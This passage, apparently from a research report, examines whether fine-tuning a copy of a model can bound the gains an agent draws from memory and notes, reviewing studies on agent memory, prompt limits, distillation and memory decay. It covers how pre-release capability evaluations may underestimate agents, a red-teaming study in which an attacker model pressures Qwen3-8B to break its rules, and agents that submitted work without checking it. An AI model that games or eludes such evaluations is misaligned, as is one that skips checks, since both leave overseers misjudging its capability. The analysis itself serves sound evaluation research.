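With transcripts in its context, the agent spent less time exploring. It searched the code and surveyed the laboratory's rooms less often, and it almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. Its successful attempts were also shorter than the baseline agent's, so it was not simply giving up sooner.

But it also skipped steps it still needed. On the SQL tasks, it increasingly submitted a correction without running any query to test it, although knowing how the database is organised is not enough to show that a new query is right.

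When the researchers added GRPO, the agent kept most of its time savings and checked its work more often. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, at $29.75 each. In one attempt with transcripts alone, the agent asked three roommates for $31.25 each and submitted without checking. In an attempt with transcripts and GRPO, it requested the right amounts and read the requests back before submitting. It succeeded at this task in 10 of 16 attempts without GRPO and in all 16 with it.

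GRPO may correct bad shortcuts because it rewards what works on the present task, regardless of what is in the transcripts. SDPO does not correct them if the teacher takes the same shortcuts. The teacher sees a successful attempt, so it has little need to explore, and the model may learn to skip exploring even when it has no hint. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They also did not force or forbid the checks, so it is not certain that checking caused the higher scores.

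### What happens when the task changes

The environments in these tests stayed the same from one task to the next. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, had studied four ways in which the world can change between stages of learning. They compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B:

- GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, and ACE maintains a written playbook. Neither changes the weights.
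- SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SDFT does the same while holding the model close to its previous version.
- GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning. The SDPO here trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so its results are not comparable with those above.
- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress long texts into a small number of extra or temporary values inside the model.

| What changes | Task | Learning through text | Learning through weights |
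|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | Software tools, then financial questions, then biology | GEPA rose by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three |
| Individual facts | Facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia | GEPA learned the most changes, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on changed facts, on average |
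| A slow trend | Predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares will rise | GEPA and ACE got worse on future years | SDFT reached about 62% on future years, against about 50% for the untrained model |
| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | Chains of steps in a copy of Gmail | ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains | SFT on a stronger agent's work raised an 8-billion-weight model from 0% to 40.0% |

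The two compression methods hardly improved the model's ability to learn new tasks. Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are not enough in most of these settings, because they fit each stage quickly and then do worse on the next.

Some of this evidence is weak. When the researchers removed formatting changes from the Wikipedia data and gave partial credit for answers, most methods scored about the same as the untrained model, and SDFT's apparent damage to unchanged facts disappeared. The share-price test had only 50 test reports per year, so chance alone could move a year's score by about seven points. The weight methods also had only about 16 updates per stage in the first three settings.

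The domain result is more convincing, but it matters less for a capability ceiling than for a product that has to do every job well. GEPA carried one set of instructions through the stages and rewrote it for each one. A user could save the finance instructions before the biology stage and reload them later. A valid ceiling therefore has to be at least as high as GEPA's high score at the end of the finance stage, even though GEPA later overwrote those instructions.

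The Gmail chains are closest to the work of a deployed agent, and the playbook helped on them at every chain length. However, the researchers kept no separate test chains for ACE, so the playbook may have included procedures for the same chains it was tested on. They also used different model sizes for ACE and SFT, so the two can't be compared directly.

### Other comparisons point in both directions

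GEPA looks better when it has to learn only one task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) learns from written records of an agent's attempts. A language model reads a few attempts and the evaluator's comments on them, works out what went wrong and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps the new instructions if they score better. It also keeps alternatives that do best on particular examples, so the search does not get stuck improving a single prompt.

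On six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, the untrained system averaged 45.2%. GRPO raised this to 48.9% with 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA raised it to 54.9% with about 3,900. GEPA's largest lead was on questions that require combining several documents, where it scored 62.3% and GRPO scored 43.3%. On competition mathematics, GRPO scored higher, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

These results come from separate test questions, so GEPA did more than memorize answers. But GRPO hardly worked on some benchmarks, and on a test of following instructions it finished slightly below the untrained system. GEPA also had richer feedback, since it could read comments such as error messages, while GRPO received only a score. The main comparison used LoRA adapters, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when GRPO could change all the weights, so the adapter's small size is unlikely to be the whole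 explanation.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found the opposite on a task where Qwen3-8B had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had three tries per scenario and adjusted its messages after each one. After 100 scenarios, the success rates were as follows:

| Method | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% |
| Context | 24.1% |
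| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 43.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 49.0% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 75.2% |

The final test included scenarios the models had trained on. On scenarios they had not yet seen, context averaged 28.3% and the training methods averaged between 37.0% and 61.2%, so training's lead was not just due to memorization.

The context method in this experiment was quite limited. It listed past attacks and verdicts in up to 20,000 tokens but left out the model's own replies, so the agent could read how others had attacked it but had little to show what a good defence looked like. The task also tests something closer to a propensity than a capability, which is whether the model keeps to its rules under pressure. Training may be especially good at instilling such a habit.

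SDPO was the best method in Fallah and colleagues' study and the worst in Mirtaheri and colleagues'. Besides the difference in task, a likely reason is how much training each team got from an attempt. Fallah and colleagues kept attempts available for up to 50 updates. This reuse mattered in their tests, where SDPO scored only 45.3% when attempts expired after one update. Mirtaheri and colleagues made one update per round of attempts. A poor result from one training recipe is therefore weak evidence about what training in general could extract from the same experience.

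The task can also determine which method works. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model's weights with rewriting its harness, which includes its instructions, tool-handling code and stopping rules. The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion weights for search and mathematics, and 4 billion for chess puzzles.

| Domain | Harness only | Weights only | Both, in alternation |
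|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching | 38.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Chess puzzles | 19.8% | 22.2% | 29.8% |

In the search task, the original harness returned only one passage per search and ended after two turns. Rewriting it more than doubled how often the agent found a document containing the answer. The agent needed 31,000 attempts to reach the same score this way, compared with 530,000 through training. In mathematics, the model rambled until it hit the length limit in 96% of its answers. Training cut this to 31%, but no rewrite of the harness could make the untrained model stop in time.

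Kim and colleagues report each run's best score on the test questions, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would on new questions. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the harness changes, so the results are better evidence of what a skilled engineer could add to a small model than of what the small model would write in its own notes.

### What a weights-only test would have missed

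Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison bears on the extraction condition. If evaluators had trained a copy of the model with GRPO on the same sequence of tasks, testing it with an empty memory on each task before training on that task, its average score would have been 37.0%. The original model averaged 49.4% with transcripts. Let $E$ be the experience gathered before each test. For this model and training recipe, $S(\theta^{*}_{E}, \varnothing)$ was on average lower than $S(\theta, m_{E})$, so the tests would have understated the agent's score by about 12 points.

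The two agents' experience was only roughly the same. Both attempted the same tasks in the same order, with 32 attempts at each task, but each agent learned from its own attempts. GRPO also trained only on text the model produced. When the agent read a page of documentation, a later prompt could include that page, but the page could affect training only through the actions the agent took after reading it. The comparison did not include augmented fine-tuning, which would have turned the documentation into training data.

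An evaluator making a serious effort would also train for much longer. GRPO used 704 attempts and 176 updates in the code-repair environment, while Kim and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of attempts. More training would probably have raised the 37.0%, perhaps above 49.4%. The GEPA comparison gives some reason to doubt this, because GRPO used 24,000 attempts there and still did worse on five of the six benchmarks.

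In another respect, the experiment favoured training, because the GRPO agent practised in the same environment where the researchers tested it. Evaluators working before release would not have that environment, and more computing time would not make up for the lack of it.

As with the password, evaluators could give their trained copy any local facts in the transcripts, such as the names of commands. Such facts probably account for much of the gain on the apps. They cannot account for every gain, because transcripts from each of the other three environments also improved code repair in a follow-up test, and a record of measuring melting points, for example, contains no facts about xarray. Such a record might show the agent how to work towards a goal and finish in time, which evaluators could perhaps have elicited with better instructions. The follow-up tested only two agents from each environment,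 all from a single task order, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Whether the gains add up

The fine-tuned score may also have to bound the capability of a system that combines training with memory, and results for such systems are mixed. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, the agent with both scored 51.6%. It would have scored 57.6% if the separate gains from training and memory had added up, so the gains partly overlapped.

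Adding transcripts to GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points, from 37.0% to 51.6%, while adding GRPO to the best transcripts raised it by only 2.2 points. An evaluator who tested the trained model without memory would have missed most of the combined system's gain.

The researchers also took two finished agents from each environment and removed either the notes or the trained weights. The complete agent did better than either part alone in all eight cases. On code repair, one agent scored 43.8% with both, 32.1% with only its trained weights and 23.6% with only its transcripts. The agents had already seen the test tasks, and the weights had been trained with transcripts present, so removing the transcripts put the weights at a disadvantage. Even so, the results show that a trained model's score with an empty memory is not necessarily an upper bound on its score with its memory restored.

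In other cases, one kind of learning makes the other possible. In the mathematics result from Kim and colleagues, for example, rewriting the harness achieved almost nothing until training had shortened the model's answers. The agent also scored higher when they alternated between training and rewriting the harness (48.3% on search and 24.8% on mathematics) than when they finished all the training first (43.0% and 15.6%). Evaluators who fine-tune a copy and add good notes afterwards could therefore underestimate what someone with access to the weights might achieve by developing both together.

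Combining the two can also make performance much worse. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to do simulated household tasks and another to write a helper program to guide the first. Training both together gave a success rate of 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training the weights alone and 80.5% for improving the program alone. But when they trained the two models in long separate phases, success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 31.5%.

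Part of the problem was that a program written for an earlier version of the model did more harm as the model changed. In one task, the program failed to detect that a sponge was already clean and kept sending the agent back to wash it. The later model finished the task in 14 turns without the program but ran out of time with it. The model itself had also become worse, and its score without the program fell from 82.5% to 48.0% between two stages.

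An agent's notes differ from these helper programs, but they too can carry habits that suit only the model that wrote them. Such a mismatch is another reason a fine-tuned copy with the original agent's notes might score lower than the original. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' app tasks, the agent with transcripts scored 78.2% without GRPO and 74.5% with it, though the difference is within the margin of error.

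## What can be proved about one channel bounding the other

An experiment compares one training recipe with one way of filling the context, so a better version of either could reverse the result. A proof could cover every recipe. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) comes closest to such a proof, giving an exact law for how much a model gains from data it either reads or trains on.

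### The value of a memory in bits

Chlon and Huang score a prediction by its code length, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the answer that turned out to be right. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. Let $Q$ be the right answer to a new question, and $p_0$ the base model's prediction before it learns anything from the data. Let $Z$ be what the model keeps of the data. If the model reads them, $Z$ is the internal state it computes from its context. If it trains on them, $Z$ is the new weights. The gain is the number of bits saved:

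$$\Gamma = \log_2 \frac{p(Q \mid Z)}{p_0(Q)}.$$

Each doubling of the probability on the right answer is worth 1 bit. On average, the gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q; Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P^*_{Q \mid Z} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid Z)\bigr).$$

$P^*_Q$ stands for the true probabilities of the answers, and $P^*_{Q \mid Z}$ for the true probabilities once $Z$ is known. $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode an outcome when we predict with $p$ and the truth is $P$.

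- The first term, the mutual information $I(Q; Z)$, is the number of bits that $Z$ stores about the answer.
- The second is the prior repair, the gain from correcting the model's general expectations. Even a context with no information about the question can provide it. Chlon and Huang use this to explain why examples with random labels can still improve a model's answers, since they show the format and the possible labels.
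- The third is the decoding loss, the number of bits by which the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction that $Z$ allows.

The one-line proof consists of writing the gain as a sum of three logarithms, in which everything except $p(Q \mid Z)$ and $p_0(Q)$ cancels, and then taking averages. It assumes only that the model builds $Z$ from the data, plus perhaps some unrelated randomness, without seeing the answer. The law therefore holds for any model and training method, but it does not predict how large the decoding loss will be.

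### Certificates and a storage budget

The decoding loss is never negative, so the first two terms put a ceiling on the gain. Let $X$ be the data, $X_w$ the part that fits in the context window, and $C$ the most bits that a fine-tune could store about the data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_{\text{context}}] \leq I(Q; X_w) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_{\text{fine-tune}}] \leq \min\{I(Q; X),\, C\} + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0).$$

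If the measured gain from one channel exceeds the ceiling on the other, the first channel beats every method under that ceiling, including untried ones. Chlon and Huang call this a certificate. They tested certificates on a small transformer of 104,194 weights they had trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context. They could issue certificates in 25 of 64 comparisons, and all 25 agreed with the measured winner. On three other models, which handle tables, three-dimensional shapes and depth in photographs, they could issue certificates in 36 of 96 comparisons, again without an error.

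In the regression test, full fine-tuning was certified once it had at least 16 times as many examples as the window could hold. This is the nearest thing to a proof of the extraction condition, that training gains at least as much as reading. But the certificate covers only memories confined to the last 8 or 16 examples, and an agent's notes can preserve lessons from work that left the window months earlier. When all the examples did fit in the window, every training schedule Chlon and Huang tried made predictions worse, and reading the examples did better than training by 2.7 to 7.0 bits.

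In the same test, certificates in favour of context appeared only against tiny adapters that stored 2 or 4 bits. Full fine-tuning can store so much that a capacity ceiling doesn't matter. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, a context of 76,000 tokens holds at most 1.3 million bits, while 9 billion weights of 16 bits each hold 144 billion bits. Chlon and Huang point out that those weights already contain everything from the original training, but a notes file would still be a small addition.

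Chlon and Huang's storage budget is the minimum information that a fixed replacement for a context, such as new weights, must store. To reproduce the model's in-context outputs $\hat{Y}$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits over a set of questions, the replacement must store at least $I(\hat{Y}; X) - \varepsilon$ bits about the data $X$. They tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with a table of four facts that held 12 bits, of which only 5.14 affected the model's outputs. Eight of their 13 replacements stored less than 5.14 bits, and all eight missed the original outputs by at least the predicted amount. A replacement that meets the minimum can still fail.

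All these guarantees concern the probability a model assigns to held-out answers, and none of the tests had a language-model agent carry out a task. Probability and accuracy can disagree even in simple classification. On a table of speech sounds, TabPFN, which reads its examples in context, had a shorter average code length (0.61 bits per label) than XGBoost, which trains on them (0.81), but XGBoost's labels were right slightly more often. Average code length is an even weaker guide to the success of an agent when that success may depend on one decision in two hundred.

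### A copy trained before the experience exists

Chlon and Huang compare two ways of learning from the same data, but evaluators train their copy before the agent's experience exists. The law also covers that case, though Chlon and Huang do not apply it there, and the application and example below are not theirs.

Treat everything public at the time of the evaluation as fixed, and let $P^*$ be the true probabilities given all of it. If the evaluators train only on public data, the resulting weights $\theta^{*}_{D}$ contain no information about the agent's later experience. Then $I(Q; \theta^{*}_{D}) = 0$, and only the prior repair remains:

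$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_{\text{early}}] = \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \text{decoding loss} \;\leq\; \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0).$$

The original model with notes $m_E$ can gain the same prior repair and also whatever the notes add. The difference between the two is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_{\text{notes}}] - \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_{\text{early}}] = I(Q; m_E) + \text{dec}_{\text{early}} - \text{dec}_{\text{notes}},$$

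where "dec" is the decoding loss of each. Notes can therefore win by holding new information, or because the model makes better use of them than training made of the public data.

Suppose the answer is a device's recovery code, a string of 20 bits. The base model assigns equal probability to all $2^{20}$ strings, so its log loss on the correct one is 20 bits. Public manuals narrow the code to 8 equally likely strings. A copy fine-tuned on the manuals can assign each of these a probability of 1/8, which reduces the loss to 3 bits, so it gains at most 17 bits. Later, the agent sees the code while working and writes it in its notes, which supply the other 3 bits. If the manuals don't narrow the code at all, the earlier fine-tuning gains 0 bits and the notes supply all 20.

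| | Manuals leave 8 strings | Manuals narrow nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior repair | 17 bits | 0 bits |
| New information in the notes | 3 bits | 20 bits |
| Most the early fine-tune can gain | 17 bits | 0 bits |
| Most the original model can gain with the notes | 20 bits | 20 bits |

No amount of computing time would close either gap, because the missing bits were not in the evaluators' data. How much a gap matters depends on the task. If the device allows eight guesses, a copy that is 3 bits short always gets in, while a copy that is 20 bits short would need about half a million guesses on average.

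The limit applies to what the copy knows when the test starts. If the test runs on the real device and the copy can explore it, the copy may find the code itself, and good training could make it faster at this than the original agent. Evaluators could also give the copy the code, as with the password.

Training may be good at prior repair. Chlon and Huang compared GPT-2 with four short passages of Shakespeare in its context to GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same four. On new passages, the fine-tuned model did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The original passages contained nothing about the particular new ones, so the advantage came from adapting to Shakespeare in general. This gives some support to the evaluators' method, since a general skill at break-ins would also be learned from many unrelated examples.

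### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Mutual information does not measure how hard an answer is to work out. Suppose an open-source program contains a flaw that nobody has noticed. Because the code is public, the flaw's location follows from public data and counts entirely as prior repair under the law. In principle, the early copy could gain all of it, because some setting of the model's weights would make it name the right line. But training on practice puzzles may never reach that setting, and the shortfall then appears in the law as decoding loss. An agent that found the flaw after weeks of testing could read the location from its notes. The fine-tuning bound would fail here even though the agent's experience added no information in the law's sense.

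A claim that good weights exist is therefore weaker than the claim evaluators need:

$$\max_{\theta'} S(\theta', \varnothing) \;\geq\; S(\theta^{*}_{D}, \varnothing).$$

The left side is the best score any weights could achieve. The right side is the score of the weights that the evaluators' training produced, and they can use only this score as a ceiling.

The gap between context and training can be large even on an easy task. Chlon and Huang had GPT-2 continue 512-token passages that were either in its context or in its training data. With the passage in context, it needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token. With the passage in training data, it needed 5.44 to 6.64 after one pass, 2.91 to 4.46 after four, and 0.23 to 0.36 after sixteen. Someone who stopped after four passes might have wrongly concluded that training could not match context.

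### What a prompt can express

The same distinction applies to notes, since a text that would make a frozen model succeed may exist without the agent ever writing it. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) looked for limits on what any such text could do. They studied prefixes, vectors placed before the input at every layer. A prefix can take values that match no word, so it can do everything an ordinary prompt can and more.

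In a transformer, each position $i$ divides its attention among the others, giving a share $A_{ij}$ to position $j$. If a prefix takes a share $a_i$, the rest become

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Adding a prefix shrinks all the old attention shares by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same, whereas fine-tuning can change the ratios. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order, but tuning a prefix did not. They conclude that a context can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* similarly describes data sets that a single-layer transformer can memorize through fine-tuning but not through prompt tuning.

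This would strongly support the fine-tuning bound if it held for large models. But the formula assumes that the prefix leaves the vectors at the other positions unchanged, which is true only in the first layer. By the second layer, those vectors already contain information from the prefix. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably altered the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes altered them more. Some of that change could be the uniform shrinking that the formula allows.

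Later proofs point the other way. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one transformer of fixed size can compute anything computable, given the right prompt. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) construct prompts of freely chosen vectors that make an untrained one-layer attention network with random weights approximate any sufficiently smooth function. Their prompt makes the network estimate an unknown value by averaging known values nearby, as a classical statistical method does. In effect, the prompt supplies the function and the network only looks it up, so the construction is a fair model of an agent that receives a finished manual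 but a poor model of one discovering a skill.

Agents write their notes in ordinary text, which is more restrictive than free vectors. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, there are only 10 one-token prompts but $10^{10}$ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question, so no one-token prompt can make a given model produce most of those assignments. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers to a given accuracy using text prompts of practical length. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely enable a model to succeed if it fails without one, while prompts much longer than the task tend to make it give the same answer to every question of the same length.

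Finding a good prompt is also hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a working prompt exists is NP-complete and that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves either problem efficiently in every case. This helps evaluators a little, because an agent may never find the most dangerous note it could write. But the proof relies on specially constructed transformers, and an agent that can learn from error messages needs only a good note, not the best one.

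Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a more intuitive account of the limits. They treat a trained model as having beliefs about which task it faces, based on the tasks it was trained on. A prompt is evidence that shifts those beliefs. On this view, no prompt can get the model to do certain tasks, and only changing its weights can. It is hard to say which tasks those are for a model trained on much of the internet.

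### Weights that do the work of a context

If weights can always reproduce what a context does, notes have no advantage in principle. For a single token, they can. Inside a transformer, attention mixes information from the context into the vector for the current token, and a weight matrix $W$ then acts on the result. Let $a$ be this vector without the context and $a_C$ the vector with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the change

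$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

has exactly the effect of the context, because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the proof to modern models with many layers. In their tests on Gemma 3, the altered model without the prompt generated the same text as the original model with it.

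This proves only that such a change exists. Computing the formula's $a_C$ term requires reading the context, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate the change for every token. Dherin and colleagues think that no single fixed change can match a context exactly in general. They found a good approximation by fitting one change to many questions, but only in a one-layer model that solved linear regression problems.

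Context distillation, which includes the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used, is a practical way to look for fixed weights of this kind. With $\theta_0$ for the teacher's original weights, $\theta$ for the student's, $x$ for a question and $c$ for the context that only the teacher sees, training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

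Gou, Tu and colleagues applied this to agents in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (July 2026) and called it Experience Distillation. Their agents attempted 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games several times each, with the earlier attempts in context. The teacher then received a condensed record of those attempts. At each step of the record, it chose what to do next, and the student learned to make the same choice without the record. The distillation required no further runs in the environment.

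| Method | Software tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Direct fine-tuning on the records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

Distillation kept 64.8% of the gain from context on the software tasks and 93.4% on the games. Direct fine-tuning on the same records kept 3.8% on the software tasks and lost a little on the games. Reinforcement learning did worse than distillation despite using 9.6 times as many attempts on the software tasks and 57.2 times as many on the games. Weights that contained most of the lessons therefore existed, but two standard training methods, direct fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, did not produce them.

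A further test on two of the games shows how the search can fail. Gou and colleagues let the student make its own attempts while the teacher, which had the experience, corrected them. With the same amount of compute, this kept only 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain, against 96.7% and 98.4% for the usual method. They suggest that a student without the experience rarely makes the good decisions, so the teacher has little to reinforce. Reinforcement learning during an evaluation has the same weakness, since it can reward only what the model tries.

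Someone who has an agent's records and access to its weights can therefore make many of the gains permanent and start again with an empty context. Gou and colleagues repeated this cycle five times on the games, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. This makes the context window less of a limit on how much open-weight models can gain from experience.

Before release, evaluators have no such records. If $c$ is empty in the formula above, the teacher and student are the same model, so the difference between them is already zero and training changes nothing. Evaluators could instead collect experience in practice environments and distil that. Gou and colleagues tested their model on 494 software tasks absent from its experience, and distillation raised its success rate from 4.6% to 8.8%. The gain was about the same on tasks from unfamiliar code bases, so the model had learned something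 general. But the gain was about 4 percentage points, compared with 46 on the tasks the agent had practised.

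## Where accumulated memory stops helping

If memory could never add more than a few points to an agent's score, evaluators could cover it with a safety margin. Write $\delta$ for the margin they add to the fine-tuned score and $m_t$ for the agent's memory after $t$ tasks. The margin is large enough if

$$S(\theta^{*}, \varnothing) + \delta \;\geq\; \max_t\, S(\theta, m_t).$$

The right side is the agent's peak score, even if the score later declines, because a user can save a good memory and reload it, as with GEPA's finance instructions.

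### Memories that get worse with use

Many agents keep rewriting their notes by having a language model merge the record of a new task with the existing lessons into a revised set. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this consolidation and tests what happens when an agent does it many times. The benchmarks included household tasks (ALFWorld), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated apps (AppWorld). The researchers also built a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

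On ScienceWorld, the agent's score peaked around step 20 and had declined by step 100, in some cases to below its score without memory. On WebShop, an agent using a method that turns past attempts into reusable workflows succeeded 64% of the time after learning from 8 attempts, but only 20% of the time after learning from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent can get worse on the problems its memory came from. They took 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from them, with the correct solutions in view. After ten rounds of updating the lessons one puzzle at a time, it solved only 10 of the 19, but it still solved nearly all of them when it wrote lessons from all 19 at once.

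Part of this drop may come from how the researchers chose the puzzles. GPT-5.4 doesn't solve the same puzzles on every run, so a set chosen from its successes probably includes some it solved by luck, and its score might fall on a second try even without notes. A larger, more convincing test used 33 puzzles that the model had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. Its average score on them was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten rounds. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

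A single bad entry in an agent's memory can do a lot of harm. In WebShop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking through pages of search results when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

### What the agent loses when it rewrites

Rewriting could damage a memory in several ways. The model may drop useful details when it first turns an example into a lesson, old lessons may bias how it reads new examples, and repeated edits may degrade correct lessons. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do during an update. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families, where it scored 38.6% without memory.

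| What the agent does with each new solved puzzle | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Writes lessons and may rewrite old ones | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons but cannot change old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but cannot edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the solved puzzle itself and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Making the memory append-only raised the score by 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons during each update brought the total gain to 26.8 points. The 6.8-point gain alone is weak evidence against rewriting, because the score with rewriting had a standard deviation of that size across runs. Letting the agent delete lessons without rewriting them gained 20.8 points, which is stronger evidence.

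Hiding old lessons from an agent is useful as an experiment but is a poor product design. When the puzzles arrived eight at a time, an agent that could not see its earlier lessons wrote nearly five times as many entries as one that could, scored slightly lower, and eventually overran its context window. Even at its best, this method did worse than keeping the raw solutions, so the first version of a lesson leaves out some information.

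Longer prompts do not explain the decline. Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with unsolved puzzles until it reached about 790,000 tokens, and scores fell by less than four points.

### How high the peak can be

Memory can still produce large gains. Raw solutions roughly doubled GPT-5.4's score on new puzzles, and the agent did not get worse as it collected more of them. On ALFWorld, raw records took GPT-5.4-mini from 52% to 91%, a gain of nearly 40 points, which is a larger margin than most evaluators would add to a score. However, both gains relied on correct solutions or expert demonstrations from the same kinds of task, so they are better evidence of how much a model can gain from good records than of how good its own records would be.

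The gains were smaller when agents managed their own memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four models the software of a general-purpose coding agent and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their notes.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

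At their peaks, the agents had gained between 2 and 22 points. The true peaks are probably somewhat lower, because the test had only 50 puzzles and the best of several scores usually includes some luck. GPT-5.5 solved only one more puzzle at its peak, but it had the least room to improve.

Raw records eventually stop helping too. In another of the long-prompt tests, GPT-5.5 scored 61.0% with 400 solved puzzles in its context and 59.2% with 1,200. It had scored 44.2% with 400 unsolved ones, so the solutions helped, but tripling their number didn't raise the score. The puzzles come from a limited set of families, and 400 examples may contain most of what there is to learn about them. A company's computer systems keep changing, so an agent working on them might keep learning for longer.

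### The wrong note for the task

A correct lesson can still lower an agent's score if the agent applies it to the wrong task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured this on a sequence of code repairs covering nine families of bugs, some of which recur. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-Next, could write itself a skill of up to 360 characters. Each skill was accepted or rejected based on a set of tests.

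In eight runs that began with boundary errors, the agent's first skill raised its score on those errors by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent applied that skill to every repair, its score on one other family of errors fell by 0.461. Averaged over the whole sequence, the agent scored 0.775 with no new skills, 0.713 when it used the skill on every repair, and 0.816 when it used the same skill only on boundary errors.

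In a longer experiment, each family of bugs had its own skill. The agent's final score was 0.862 when it read the right skill, 0.764 with only its initial instructions, and 0.686 when Cheng and colleagues deliberately gave it the wrong skill. Choosing the right skill required knowing which family a bug belonged to, and more than half of the average gain disappeared when a trained router had to identify the family. A human attacker with a good skill library would have less trouble, since they could pick the right file by hand.

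The agent's learning also seemed to level off. Across 27 runs, the tests accepted 63 of its skills, each the first for its family, but never accepted a replacement. This plateau depended partly on how strict the tests were. With a looser rule, the agent accepted 287 updates and finished at 0.953, although 11 of those updates lowered its score at the next check. A company might prefer the stricter rule because it avoids sudden failures, while someone seeking the highest possible score would choose the looser one. A plateau in a product that uses the stricter rule therefore does not show where memory gains end.

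Task-specific memory barely helped a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.914 with it and 0.909 without it. The model could already do most of these repairs, so a 360-character note could add little.

### What does not fit in the window

An agent could avoid faulty lessons by keeping everything, but the context window limits how much it can read. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Text and audio take much less space, and about 40 million tokens might be enough for several months of work experience, but that is about 40 times Claude Code's million-token window.

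Agents summarise their context when it fills up, a step called compaction. This usually loses information, which the agent cannot recover unless it has saved the original elsewhere.

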